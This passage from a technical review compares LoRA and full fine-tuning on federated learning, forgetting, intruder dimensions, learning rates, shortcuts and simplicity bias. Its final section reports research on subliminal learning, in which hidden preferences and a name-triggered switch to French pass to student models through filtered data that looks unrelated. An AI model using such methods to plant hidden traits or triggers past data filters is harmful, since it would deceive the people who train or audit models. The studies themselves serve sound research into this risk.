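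Other results favour routing even at equal size. *Score the Update, Not the Token* (2026) introduces a routed adapter that beat LoRA by 3.0 points on commonsense tasks and by 3.9 on a mixture of maths, programming, commonsense and medicine, both with Llama-3.2-3B. A smaller version with the same parameter count as LoRA beat it by about 2.4 points on the mixture, tying the best earlier routed method. In *Less is More*, HydraLoRA scored 86.1 on commonsense tasks with LLaMA3-8B, while ordinary LoRA scored 83.3 at rank 32 and 82.7 at rank 64, where it had more trained parameters than HydraLoRA.

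The learning rate could still account for some of these gaps, because Liu and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴ for every method. The baseline can also differ between papers by more than these gains. LoRA at rank 16 scored 80.8 on commonsense tasks in *Less is More*, but the figures in *Score the Update, Not the Token* imply 84.4 for LoRA with Llama-3.1-8B, a close successor to the model in *Less is More*, trained on the same data. Tuning the learning rate nearly erased the differences between LoRA variants in *Learning Rate Matters*, and He and colleagues found that the best variant led ordinary LoRA by only 0.08 points on school maths when each ran at its best rate. The ten methods in *Learning Rate Matters* did not include routed multi-expert adapters, so it is unclear how much of the gain from routing would remain if the learning rate were tuned for each method.

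### Users with different data

Federated learning adds another difficulty, because users with different data train separately and a server repeatedly averages their updates. *SLoRA* (Babakniya, Elkordy and colleagues, 2023) divided news articles among 100 users and varied how much the mix of topics differed between them. The gap between full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods widened as the users' data became less alike, for both models and both datasets tested.

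They also compared LoRA adapters of rank 20 and rank 190. Each table cell gives the accuracy at rank 20, then at rank 190. In the extreme case, the users had sharply different sets of topics.

| Model and dataset | All data pooled | Users differ | Users differ extremely |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, 20 Newsgroups | 65.5, 65.9 | 54.9, 61.4 | 9.0, 40.2 |
| DistilBERT, 20 Newsgroups | 69.8, 70.0 | 65.8, 66.3 | 57.2, 58.6 |
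| ALBERT, News Category | 76.0, 76.0 | 71.0, 72.3 | 42.0, 60.7 |
| DistilBERT, News Category | 78.0, 78.4 | 71.6, 73.6 | 33.9, 49.4 |

The larger adapter mattered more as users diverged. The pooled results suggest that this happened because users with different topics train apart and the server has to reconcile their updates. The rank-addition argument would also predict this pattern, but the combined task does not need many directions, since rank 20 did almost as well as rank 190 when all the data were in one place.

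Slow learning explains some of the loss. In a later experiment with extreme differences, Babakniya and colleagues adapted more layers and trained LoRA for five times as many rounds as full fine-tuning. LoRA then came within 1.7 points of full fine-tuning with ALBERT on 20 Newsgroups (56.5 against 58.2). Their method, SLoRA, first trains a sparse selection of weights and uses the result to initialise the adapters. It reached 58.6 with adapters of the same rank, so a low-rank update could match full fine-tuning, but ordinary LoRA had failed to find one that did. On News Category with DistilBERT, SLoRA closed only part of the gap, scoring 56.1 against 50.2 for LoRA and 61.6 for full fine-tuning.

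Averaging the factors of users' adapters separately can give the wrong update. If one user has the one-number factors B = 1 and A = 1, and another has B = −1 and A = −1, both updates equal 1, but the averaged factors give 0 × 0 = 0. The server can instead average the products BA, but the result can have a rank as high as r times the number of users. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that the extra directions can push the model out of the region where training is stable.

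The table compares these approaches on users with similar data and users with different data. The language column gives RoBERTa-base's average score on four tasks, and the maths column gives Llama-2-7B's score on school maths. Each cell lists the score for users with similar data first, then the score for users with different data.

| Method | How the server combines updates | Language | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
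| Full fine-tuning | Averages the weights | 88.1, 85.5 | 35.0, 32.3 |
| FedIT | Averages A and B separately | 80.1, 74.6 | 31.3, 28.2 |
| FFA-LoRA | Averages B, with A fixed | 88.0, 81.8 | 28.0, 26.2 |
| FLoRA | Averages the products | 87.7, 80.0 | 39.8, 37.2 |
| FR-LoRA | Averages the products | 87.5, 81.6 | 44.3, 39.2 |

On the language tasks, three of the LoRA methods roughly matched full fine-tuning when users were similar but fell 4 to 6 points behind it when users differed. This is direct evidence against the idea that varied data favour LoRA, at least when the data stay with separate users.

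On maths, however, FLoRA and FR-LoRA beat full fine-tuning in both conditions. A tight rank limit is unlikely to be the reason, because both methods average the products, which lets the combined update have a higher rank. Differences between users did not clearly enlarge the lead either, as it stayed near 5 points for FLoRA and fell from 9.3 to 6.9 points for FR-LoRA. Full fine-tuning may have been at a disadvantage because Peng and colleagues used the same learning rate for all methods unless a baseline had its own settings.

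*Flow of Knowledge* (2025), a study of federated training for healthcare, describes low-rank updates as a soft constraint that improves stability when institutions hold different data. The constraint plausibly limits how far each institution's model can drift between rounds. Bossy and colleagues found similar accuracy for LoRA and full fine-tuning when three participants held different medical datasets. But the server in *Flow of Knowledge* averages the products of the institutions' low-rank matrices, so the shared update is not itself limited to rank r.

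Users may also need partly separate updates. *Breaking the Structural Identity* (2026) trained adapters for pairs of users with different labels on four language tasks and found little similarity between their updates. It concludes that one global direction cannot serve both users, but that they can share a set of directions if each user sets the strength of every direction. *SDFLoRA* (2026) gives each user a private adapter alongside a shared one, and the server combines only the shared part. Both designs let updates differ where users' needs conflict, which raising the rank of a single shared update would not do.

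### Overlap, data, noise and rank

The regression example can show when an extra direction is worth its cost. Raising the rank from r to r + 1 adds p + q − 2r − 1 free values, so it lowers the error only if the new direction's squared strength exceeds

σ²(p + q − 2r − 1)/n

The table applies this to a sixth direction, with 100 features and 50 outputs as before. The last column shows the strength a direction needs within its own group if the other nine groups do not need it.

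| Noise variance | Examples in total | Minimum strength, shared by all groups | Minimum strength, used by one group in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 300 | 0.34 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 3,000 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.68 | 2.15 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.22 | 0.68 |

In practice, a direction has to be somewhat stronger than this, because training must also find it among the noise. Still, the pattern explains why adding tasks can raise or lower the best rank. If each new task brings its own 300 examples, the strength that a private direction needs stays about the same, so unrelated tasks keep adding directions worth learning and the best rank rises. If the same 300 examples are split among more and more tasks, each task has too few to estimate its private directions well, and a low rank that learns only what the tasks share may be best. The case for a low rank is stronger when labels are noisy and weaker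 when each task has more examples.

The overlap between tasks is rarely known in advance, so each group's held-out loss is a better guide to choosing the rank than the average loss. A rank that is too low for a small group raises that group's loss even when the average barely changes. If lowering the rank reduces the loss for every group, the limit on rank is removing noise. If some groups improve while others get worse, the groups that get worse probably need directions that the adapter no longer has.

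## Abilities kept outside the fine-tuning data

Held-out examples from the training mixture can't show whether a model has lost abilities that the mixture doesn't cover. LoRA often causes less of this forgetting than full fine-tuning, and this is the best-supported of its claimed advantages. But full fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate can sometimes preserve these abilities as well as LoRA does.

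### Two different benefits

Retention can improve without any reduction in overfitting. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, approximate forgetting with a simple formula. Pretraining ends near a minimum of its own loss, where the gradient is almost zero, so a small change Δθ in the weights raises that loss by about

½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

where H describes how steeply the pretraining loss curves in each direction. Doubling the change quadruples the damage, and a change along a steep direction does more damage than an equal change along a flat one.

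Under this formula, stopping a little short of the new task's optimum avoids much of the forgetting while giving up little of the improvement. Suppose that the new task's loss is also quadratic and that training moves the weights in a straight line towards its minimum. Halfway there, the model has made 75 per cent of the possible improvement and undergone 25 per cent of the forgetting it would undergo at the minimum. At 80 per cent of the distance, it has made 96 per cent of the improvement and undergone 64 per cent of the forgetting, so the last 4 per cent of the improvement causes more than a third of the forgetting. Staying closer to the pretrained weights preserves more of the model's earlier abilities even though this example has no noise and therefore no overfitting.

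Many papers describe retaining pretrained abilities as generalisation. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) measures how well fine-tuned models still predict pretraining text, and describes those that forgot more as generalising worse. Such tests lie outside the fine-tuning data, but they measure what the models retained from pretraining.

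### Learning less and forgetting less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and on maths. For each subject, they trained separately on raw text (up to 20 billion tokens) and on question-answer pairs (73 million tokens for code and 103 million for maths). They tuned the learning rate for each method and put adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices.

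The measures of learning were HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and GSM8K, a school maths test. The measure of retention was the average score on three multiple-choice tests of commonsense and science. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Training data | Learning, LoRA | Learning, full | Retention, LoRA | Retention, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 22.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
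| Code, questions | 49.8 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 41.4 |
| Maths, raw text | 20.3 | 29.3 | 61.6 | 61.3 |
| Maths, questions | 63.4 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 55.9 |

LoRA retained much more than full fine-tuning after training on code, but hardly more after training on maths. Lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less. The learning columns show each method's best score, and the retention scores sometimes come from different checkpoints than those best scores. All LoRA scores are for rank 256 except the retention score for code questions, which is for rank 64.

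Forgetting has to be compared between models that have learned equally well, since a model that changes less will naturally forget less. On code questions, rank-256 LoRA matched the HumanEval score of full fine-tuning and forgot less. On maths questions, full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues therefore found it difficult to conclude that the two methods differ fundamentally in this trade-off.

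They also trained models on Tülu-v2-mix, a collection of conversations, maths, code and other language tasks. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, school maths and general knowledge, even at lower ranks, and forgot less after six passes through the data. LoRA can therefore reduce forgetting on mixed data too, but the experiment did not vary how mixed the data were, so it is unknown whether the mixture increased this advantage.

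#### Weight decay, dropout and output diversity

Biderman and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning on code questions with weight decay or with dropout in the attention layers, at two strengths each. Neither reduced forgetting, whereas rank-256 LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot much less. This does not make LoRA a stronger regulariser in general, because ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero rather than their pretrained values, so there is little reason to expect it to preserve pretrained abilities.

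LoRA also kept the model's answers more varied than full fine-tuning did. When each model generated 50 solutions to every HumanEval problem, the pretrained model produced the most distinct solutions, followed by LoRA and then full fine-tuning. This count is crude because it treats two programs that differ only in spacing as distinct. The extra variety did not help LoRA solve more problems. Full fine-tuning solved more than rank-256 LoRA with up to about 64 attempts per problem, and the two were equal with more attempts.

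#### The rank of full updates

Biderman and colleagues then measured how many directions full fine-tuning uses. After training on raw code, capturing 90 per cent of the squared size of an update took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical adapter has. This was already true at the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens. The number grew with further training and was higher in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices.

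A high-rank update doesn't mean that the task needs all those directions. A 4096 by 4096 matrix of random noise needs about half of its directions to explain 90 per cent of its variance, and Biderman and colleagues found that adding weak noise to a weight matrix produces singular values similar to those from full fine-tuning. They acknowledge that a good low-rank solution may exist even where full fine-tuning does not find it. They measured updates only for training on raw code, where LoRA learned clearly less than full fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on questions and answers may need fewer directions.

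### Equal accuracy and unequal forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, using LoRA and full fine-tuning, until both methods reached equivalent accuracy. They then measured the loss on a sample of pretraining text. Full fine-tuning caused more forgetting on every task, so incomplete learning cannot fully explain LoRA's better retention.

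In their LoRA runs on one of these tasks, however, forgetting kept growing after test accuracy had stopped improving. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore have moved very different distances from the pretrained weights, and the one that moved further may have gained nothing from it.

LoRA also lost its advantage under some settings. At high learning rates, it forgot more than full fine-tuning. It also forgot more when α was fixed at 8 for every rank than when α was set to twice the rank, although task accuracy was similar.

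#### Intruder dimensions

To explain these differences, Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. They looked for what they call intruder dimensions, strong directions in the fine-tuned matrix that resemble none in the pretrained one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the pretrained and the fine-tuned matrix into their singular directions.
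2. Take the ten strongest directions of the fine-tuned matrix.
3. Compare each of them with every direction of the pretrained matrix, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles).
4. Count a direction as an intruder if even its highest similarity falls below a chosen threshold.

The pretrained directions span the whole space, so an intruder dimension is always a combination of them. But it can combine so many, each with a small weight, that it resembles none of them. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions, for example, typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with any one pretrained direction.

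LoRA produces intruders because it concentrates its whole update in a few directions. Suppose an update has a squared size of 100. If the update lies in a single direction, its singular value is 10, which may rank among the strongest in the adapted matrix. If it is spread evenly over 2,000 directions, each singular value is about 0.22, too small to displace the strong pretrained ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256 but none at rank 2,048 after maths training. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the ten strongest directions.

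#### Scaling the intruders down

Across a range of learning rates on one task, RoBERTa models with more intruders forgot more, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested for a causal effect by changing the strength of the top intruder in each matrix after training:

W′ = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here σ is the intruder's singular value, and u and v are its output and input directions. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths at rank 256, setting λ to 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1 per cent. In a RoBERTa model trained to recognise duplicate questions, setting λ to 0.7 also undid a third of the forgetting, without lowering accuracy. Raising λ above 1 increased forgetting.

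This is good evidence that part of LoRA's forgetting is unnecessary for the new task. It is less certain that the damage comes from the intruders being new directions. As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down a pretrained direction of similar strength, and forgetting rose. But scaling down a pretrained direction removes some of what the model learned in pretraining, so forgetting would be expected to rise anyway. A closer control would shrink another part of the update by the same amount.

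Intruders also cannot explain why LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning has almost none and forgets more. They better explain why some LoRA runs forget more than others, but they are not the only factor. Sawada and Goyal's penalty on uneven updates reduced forgetting without reducing the model's reliance on intruders.

*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) links forgetting to changes along the strongest pretrained directions. Li, Lu and Liu compared six kinds of adapter on language and image models, tuning the learning rate for each, and LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. For every kind, undoing the changes along the strongest pretrained directions reduced forgetting the most, sometimes when this was a smaller edit than the alternatives. This fits the formula at the start of the section, in which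 the direction of a change matters as well as its size. They did not test full fine-tuning.

#### Several tasks in sequence

LoRA's advantage can reverse when a model learns one task after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before training the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at low ranks. Each new task added its own intruder dimensions. Merging also loosens the rank limit, because the combined update can have a rank as high as the sum of the adapters' ranks.

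*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.6 points with LoRA and 19.9 points with full fine-tuning. But LoRA finished with a lower average accuracy over all the tasks, at 59.5 per cent against 64.5. It must have learned the tasks much less well to begin with, so it had less accuracy to lose.

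### A narrow task and a broad ability

Low rank should protect other abilities most when the new task needs few directions. Safety training is a plausible example because earlier work suggests that one or a few directions in a model largely control whether it refuses a harmful request. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights to refuse such requests, then tested the models' safety and their performance in maths, science and programming.

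Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices made them about as safe and left their reasoning close to its original level. On the 14B model, rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and competition maths of all ranks tested, and nearly the best between safety and science. The full updates to the same model had stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers, so full fine-tuning appears to have made many changes that refusal did not require.

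Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a linear regression model that has two tasks, a base task to preserve and a new task to learn. Full fine-tuning learns the new task and forgets the base task. LoRA can learn the new task only if its rank is roughly as large as the number of directions that task needs. Any rank beyond that harms the base task, by an amount roughly proportional to

(adapter rank − directions the new task needs) / (directions the base ability uses)

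For example, a rank-8 adapter has seven spare directions if the task needs only one. The ratio of spare directions to directions used by the base ability is 0.01 if the ability uses 700, but 0.5 if it uses only 14. A broad ability such as reasoning, which uses more directions, should therefore tolerate a poorly chosen rank much better than a narrow ability would.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman checked this prediction by giving safety training to a model tuned to follow instructions rather than to reason. LoRA no longer protected the original ability effectively, as the theory predicts if following instructions uses few directions. The two kinds of model differ in other ways too, so this result supports the theory only indirectly.

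The case that favours LoRA here has very uniform training data, in which every example teaches refusal. A mixture of unrelated tasks would need a higher rank. So in this model, LoRA benefits from variety in the abilities to be preserved, but not from variety in the fine-tuning data.

### Tests in distant domains

Yang, Leng and colleagues (2024) found in *S²FT* that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on a distant domain after maths training. They trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 maths problems and tested it on commonsense questions. They also tried sparse fine-tuning, which trains a randomly chosen subset of the weights and has no rank limit. They searched for good settings for each method that trains few weights. Sparse fine-tuning did best on commonsense, followed by full fine-tuning and then LoRA. The order was the same on the harder maths tests.

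LoRA had a higher training loss than sparse fine-tuning with the same number of trained weights. Overfitting usually comes with a low training loss, so this result doesn't fit well with Yang and colleagues' suggestion that LoRA's low-rank approximation may overfit the training data. It is safer to conclude that freezing most of the weights can preserve abilities without any rank limit. The frozen layers may have helped LoRA in the same way in Xin and colleagues' study.

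Yang and colleagues also developed a structured version of sparse fine-tuning that trains selected attention heads and MLP channels. Models fine-tuned this way on varied instructions scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and problem solving, than models trained with full fine-tuning or LoRA.

| Model | Pretrained | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Structured sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.32 | 4.41 | 4.64 | 5.27 |
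| LLaMA2-7B | 3.29 | 4.45 | 4.75 | 5.20 |

LoRA came last of the three methods on both models. Yang and colleagues took all the scores except their own method's from another paper, so differences in set-up could explain some of the sparse method's lead.

The theory assumes a linear network and unlimited training data. It guarantees that the sparse method's error on another domain stays close to the pretrained model's, provided that the trained channels are largely unrelated to how the two domains differ. LoRA's error on that domain is at least as large as the difference between the two tasks. Full fine-tuning would have exactly that error once it had learned the training task perfectly, so the theorem shows no advantage for LoRA over full fine-tuning. The bound on LoRA presumably requires enough rank to learn the training task, since an adapter of rank zero would keep the pretrained model's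 error.

### Smaller learning rates and earlier stopping

If LoRA retains more because it moves the model less, then smaller steps should help full fine-tuning retain more too. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, using medical calculations and product classification. They measured general ability by instruction-following, school maths and programming. The table shows their results for two models on the medical task, in per cent.

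| Method | Learning rate | Qwen2.5-3B, medical | Qwen2.5-3B, general | Qwen3-4B, medical | Qwen3-4B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 54.6 | 33.4 | 57.8 | 54.3 |
| Full | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 49.5 | 62.0 | 54.8 | 78.4 |
| LoRA | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 17.3 | 56.7 | 23.7 | 75.7 |
| LoRA | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.6 | 58.3 | 19.5 | 76.4 |

The smaller learning rate cost full fine-tuning 3 to 5 points on the medical task and saved 24 to 29 points of general ability. It also beat LoRA in every column, but that comparison is unfair. LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and at these rates it learned little. (The table omits Gemma3-4B, for which LoRA's general score was 12.4 at both rates, probably because of a fault in the runs or the scoring.)

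Lin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on forgetting for a fixed improvement Δ on the new task:

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ is the effective size of each step and k₁ and k₂ are constants. Smaller steps shrink only the second term. The first remains however small the steps are, which fits their finding that a low learning rate does not always remove forgetting completely.

#### A fairer comparison with LoRA

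Liu and colleagues compared forgetting at each level of learning, which Lin and colleagues' table does not do. They swept the learning rate for both LoRA and full fine-tuning and saved checkpoints during training. On GPT-2 Small, with maths, code and general instructions, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher-rank adapters generally gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than lower-rank ones. The result depended on full fine-tuning using the same optimiser as pretraining.

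Keeping only the learning rate at which each method learned best reproduced Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less. Their result therefore seems to reflect how researchers choose the learning rate as well as how the methods work. Choosing the rate only for learning can push full fine-tuning to the point where the last small gain in learning brings a great deal of forgetting.

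Liu and colleagues also found full fine-tuning better on Llama-2-7B, but they tested that model with only one pass through a maths dataset. Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off on this dataset. LoRA's clearest advantage was on code with the same model, which still needs a full comparison across learning rates.

#### How much a lower rate can save

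Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, measured how much earlier ability a model loses when its training settings are chosen only for the new task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B without adapters and tested nine kinds of earlier ability. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced new-task performance by 1.0 point but preserved 9.3 points of earlier ability. On science questions, choosing settings only for the new task improved performance on it by 2.2 points but increased forgetting by 7.1 points.

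Legal questions from the US bar exam were harder to learn without losing other abilities. The settings with the best combined result raised performance on these questions by 23.3 points but lowered it elsewhere by 9.9. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 2 points, the gain shrank to 7.3. When a task requires large changes to the model, using a lower learning rate to protect other abilities can therefore sacrifice much of the gain.

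Most of the losses were in tests where the model has to write something, such as code, maths solutions or answers in a required format. Multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. Biderman and colleagues measured retention only with multiple-choice tests, so they may have underestimated forgetting with both methods.

Distance from the pretrained weights does not fully explain forgetting either. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of this distance during training, and none clearly separated the runs that forgot badly from those that did not. The direction of the change probably matters too. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) uses this idea to improve LoRA by penalising the changes that matter most for earlier abilities. The penalty reduced forgetting by about 4 points compared with ordinary LoRA, which still forgot substantially.

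#### Where smaller steps fall short

In some experiments, LoRA retained more of the model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning did at any learning rate tried. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify satellite photographs. At the learning rates chosen on validation data, LoRA reached 95.2 per cent accuracy and kept 86.4 per cent of the model's earlier accuracy on other images, while full fine-tuning reached 97.2 per cent and kept 41.2 per cent. At the lowest of four learning rates, full fine-tuning kept 55.0 per cent. A lower rate might have kept more, but it is unknown how well the model would then have learned to classify the photographs.

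A smaller learning rate can even do harm. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning examples. After one pass, the model's score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 64.2 to 54.3 at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and to 40.5 at 1 × 10⁻⁵. A second pass at the lower rate barely raised the score, although the model's maths improved. The model may have been stuck partway through learning a new style of answer, which the simple quadratic picture does not account for.

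Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that low learning rates reduced forgetting but needed substantially more training steps. They avoided the extra steps by mixing in text that the model had written before fine-tuning. This nearly eliminated forgetting even at high learning rates, unless the model had little spare capacity.

Stopping training earlier is a less reliable substitute for LoRA. Biderman and colleagues found that forgetting tended to grow with longer training, so fewer passes over the data should help somewhat. But Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting begin early in training and concluded that fewer passes would not prevent it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that full fine-tuning improved safety but weakened reasoning, even when they tested the models after every pass.

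Joshi and colleagues set a limit on forgetting and then compare gains. This method would also suit a test of LoRA, although they have not yet applied it to low-rank fine-tuning. Their bar exam task would be a good place to start, because full fine-tuning could learn little of it within a 2-point limit on forgetting. If LoRA gained clearly more under the same limit, it would be hard to attribute the difference to smaller steps alone.

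## Which patterns a low-rank update tends to learn

Two models can have the same held-out loss but have learned different patterns from the same data. A low-rank adapter should tend to learn patterns that many examples share, because learning those lowers the average loss most. Some shared patterns are unwanted, and in several experiments low-rank adapters learned hidden preferences that fully fine-tuned models mostly did not.

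### Common patterns and rare ones

Suppose the training data come from ten sources of equal size. One direction helps all ten, with a strength of 0.4. Another, independent of the first, helps only one source, with a strength of 1. As in the earlier regression examples, learning a direction lowers the error by the square of its strength. Learning the shared direction lowers the error by 0.16 in every source. Learning the other lowers it by 1 in its own source, about six times as much, but by only 0.1 on average across the ten. A rank-1 adapter that minimises the average loss would therefore learn the shared direction, while full fine-tuning could learn both.

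Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, observed something similar with disputed examples. The models learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled some of the training examples. In RoBERTa at rank 4, the loss fell by 0.59 on examples with clear agreement but rose by about 0.17 on the most disputed ones. Full fine-tuning lowered the loss on both groups. But Steele trained both methods at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA, so training may have ended with the adapters still at a stage that full fine-tuning passed through quickly.

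Shared patterns can also be misleading, and researchers call these shortcuts. In a collection of online comments, those that mention certain groups of people may be labelled toxic more often than others. A model can lower its loss by treating the mention itself as a sign of toxicity, but it will then flag harmless comments that mention those groups.

A rank limit does not reliably remove shortcuts. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fully fine-tuned three language models on four classification tasks with known shortcuts, then kept only the strongest directions of each update. This narrowed the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups of examples by 23 to 68 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. These are best-case figures, because they chose how many directions to keep by looking at the results. LoRA did not have the same effect when classifying online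 comments, where adapters of rank 16 to 256 relied on the shortcut about as much as full fine-tuning did. Sun and Troitskii suggest that full fine-tuning leaves shortcuts in the weaker directions of its update, while an adapter has to fit both the task and the shortcut into the same few directions.

### Simple features and familiar features

A feature is a property of the input that a model can use to make predictions, such as a particular word or the overall tone of a review. Neural networks often rely on simple features over complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrated an extreme case with artificial data in which one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature across examples reduced the trained network's accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex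 ones had no effect.

According to *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning has a strong simplicity bias whatever the task, whereas LoRA consistently favours features that were already common in the pretraining data. The paper calls LoRA's preference similarity bias.

Simple features are often also common in pretraining text, so distinguishing a simplicity bias from a similarity bias requires a case where they conflict. For example, one could train a model on film reviews in which every positive review, and no negative one, starts with the code "zq7". The code is simple but almost absent from pretraining text, while a favourable opinion is complex but very common. Both predict the training labels perfectly. Given a negative review that starts with the code, a model with a simplicity bias would classify it as positive, and one with a similarity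 bias would classify it as negative.

Which bias helps depends on what the model is supposed to learn. A similarity bias helps and a simplicity bias hurts if the aim is to judge opinions, but the reverse is true if a company uses the code to sort its messages. A similarity bias could also strengthen a stereotype common in the pretraining text.

Relying on pretrained features can also slow learning. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) finds that stronger pretraining can give LoRA a better start but make it adapt more slowly. In its experiments, later pretraining checkpoints were sometimes more accurate on the original task but worse on the new one after fine-tuning.

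The similarity account is hard to reconcile with the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found in LoRA's updates, unless these dimensions combine features the model already had.

### Hidden preferences in unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a model's trait to another model through training data that look unrelated to the trait. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues asked whether regularisation would limit such transfer, and found that it did the opposite. They studied three settings:

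- **Number sequences:** A teacher model with an instruction to love cats continues lists of numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything else. A student model with the same starting weights then trains on the numbers.
- **Phantom transfer:** A teacher with a preference, for instance for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions. Filters remove answers that mention or hint at the preference, and the student trains on the rest.
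- **Logit-linear selection:** The researchers take pairs of preferred and rejected answers from an existing dataset. They keep the pairs in which an instruction to love owls most raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and train the student on these.

A student trained on 25,800 number sequences with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal in 87 per cent of answers, compared with 3 per cent after full fine-tuning. When the learning rate was tuned for each rank, transfer of the animal preference fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256 for all four animals in the main comparison.

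However, Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate in a way that favoured transfer. For each student, they chose the rate that produced the strongest preference while keeping its answers coherent. When they chose the rate with the lowest held-out loss on the number sequences instead, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank. The 87 per cent is therefore closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user should expect.

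LoRA also transferred preferences more strongly than full fine-tuning in the other two settings, but the rank mattered less. The table lists the main exceptions to the steady decline.

| Case | Effect of LoRA's rank | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Some targets and datasets in the other two settings | Little | Weaker than LoRA |
| Preference added to the teacher's internal activations | Little | Weaker for owls and cats, similar for dogs |
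| 500,000 number sequences | Little | Also strong |
| Skill at counting letters | Little from rank 1 to 128 | About half of LoRA's gain |
| Answering in French when a question contains a female name | Strongest at ranks 3 to 8 | No transfer |

The French trigger seems to need about three directions, whereas one or two account for most of an animal preference. Lowering the rank may therefore strengthen transfer only until the adapter has too few directions to represent the trait.

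#### Why regularisation strengthens the transfer

Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can fit the number sequences either by memorising each one or by learning the change that shaped them all. Memorising takes more capacity with each new sequence, but learning the shared change does not. This would explain why more data also helped high ranks, and why 40 passes through 10,000 sequences helped them less than two passes through 25,800.

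*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in terms of compression. A learner should adopt a more complex feature only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. For instance, a feature that adds 1,000 bits to the model's description and saves 0.1 bits per example shortens the total description only if there are more than 10,000 examples.

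Strong weight decay on the adapter had much the same effect as a low rank. With 10,000 sequences, an ordinary rank-256 student barely acquired the cat preference. With strong weight decay, it named the cat in 79 per cent of answers, and a single direction accounted for 83 per cent of the update's squared size. In phantom transfer, penalising the distance from the pretrained weights raised transfer under full fine-tuning only slightly. Zhang and colleagues' result on weight decay may explain the difference, because a squared penalty on an adapter's two matrices favours updates with few directions, but one on the full update does not.

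However, an update spread over a very large number of directions can also transfer a preference. Full fine-tuning on a million sequences produced such an update and transferred a preference for owls in 86 per cent of answers.

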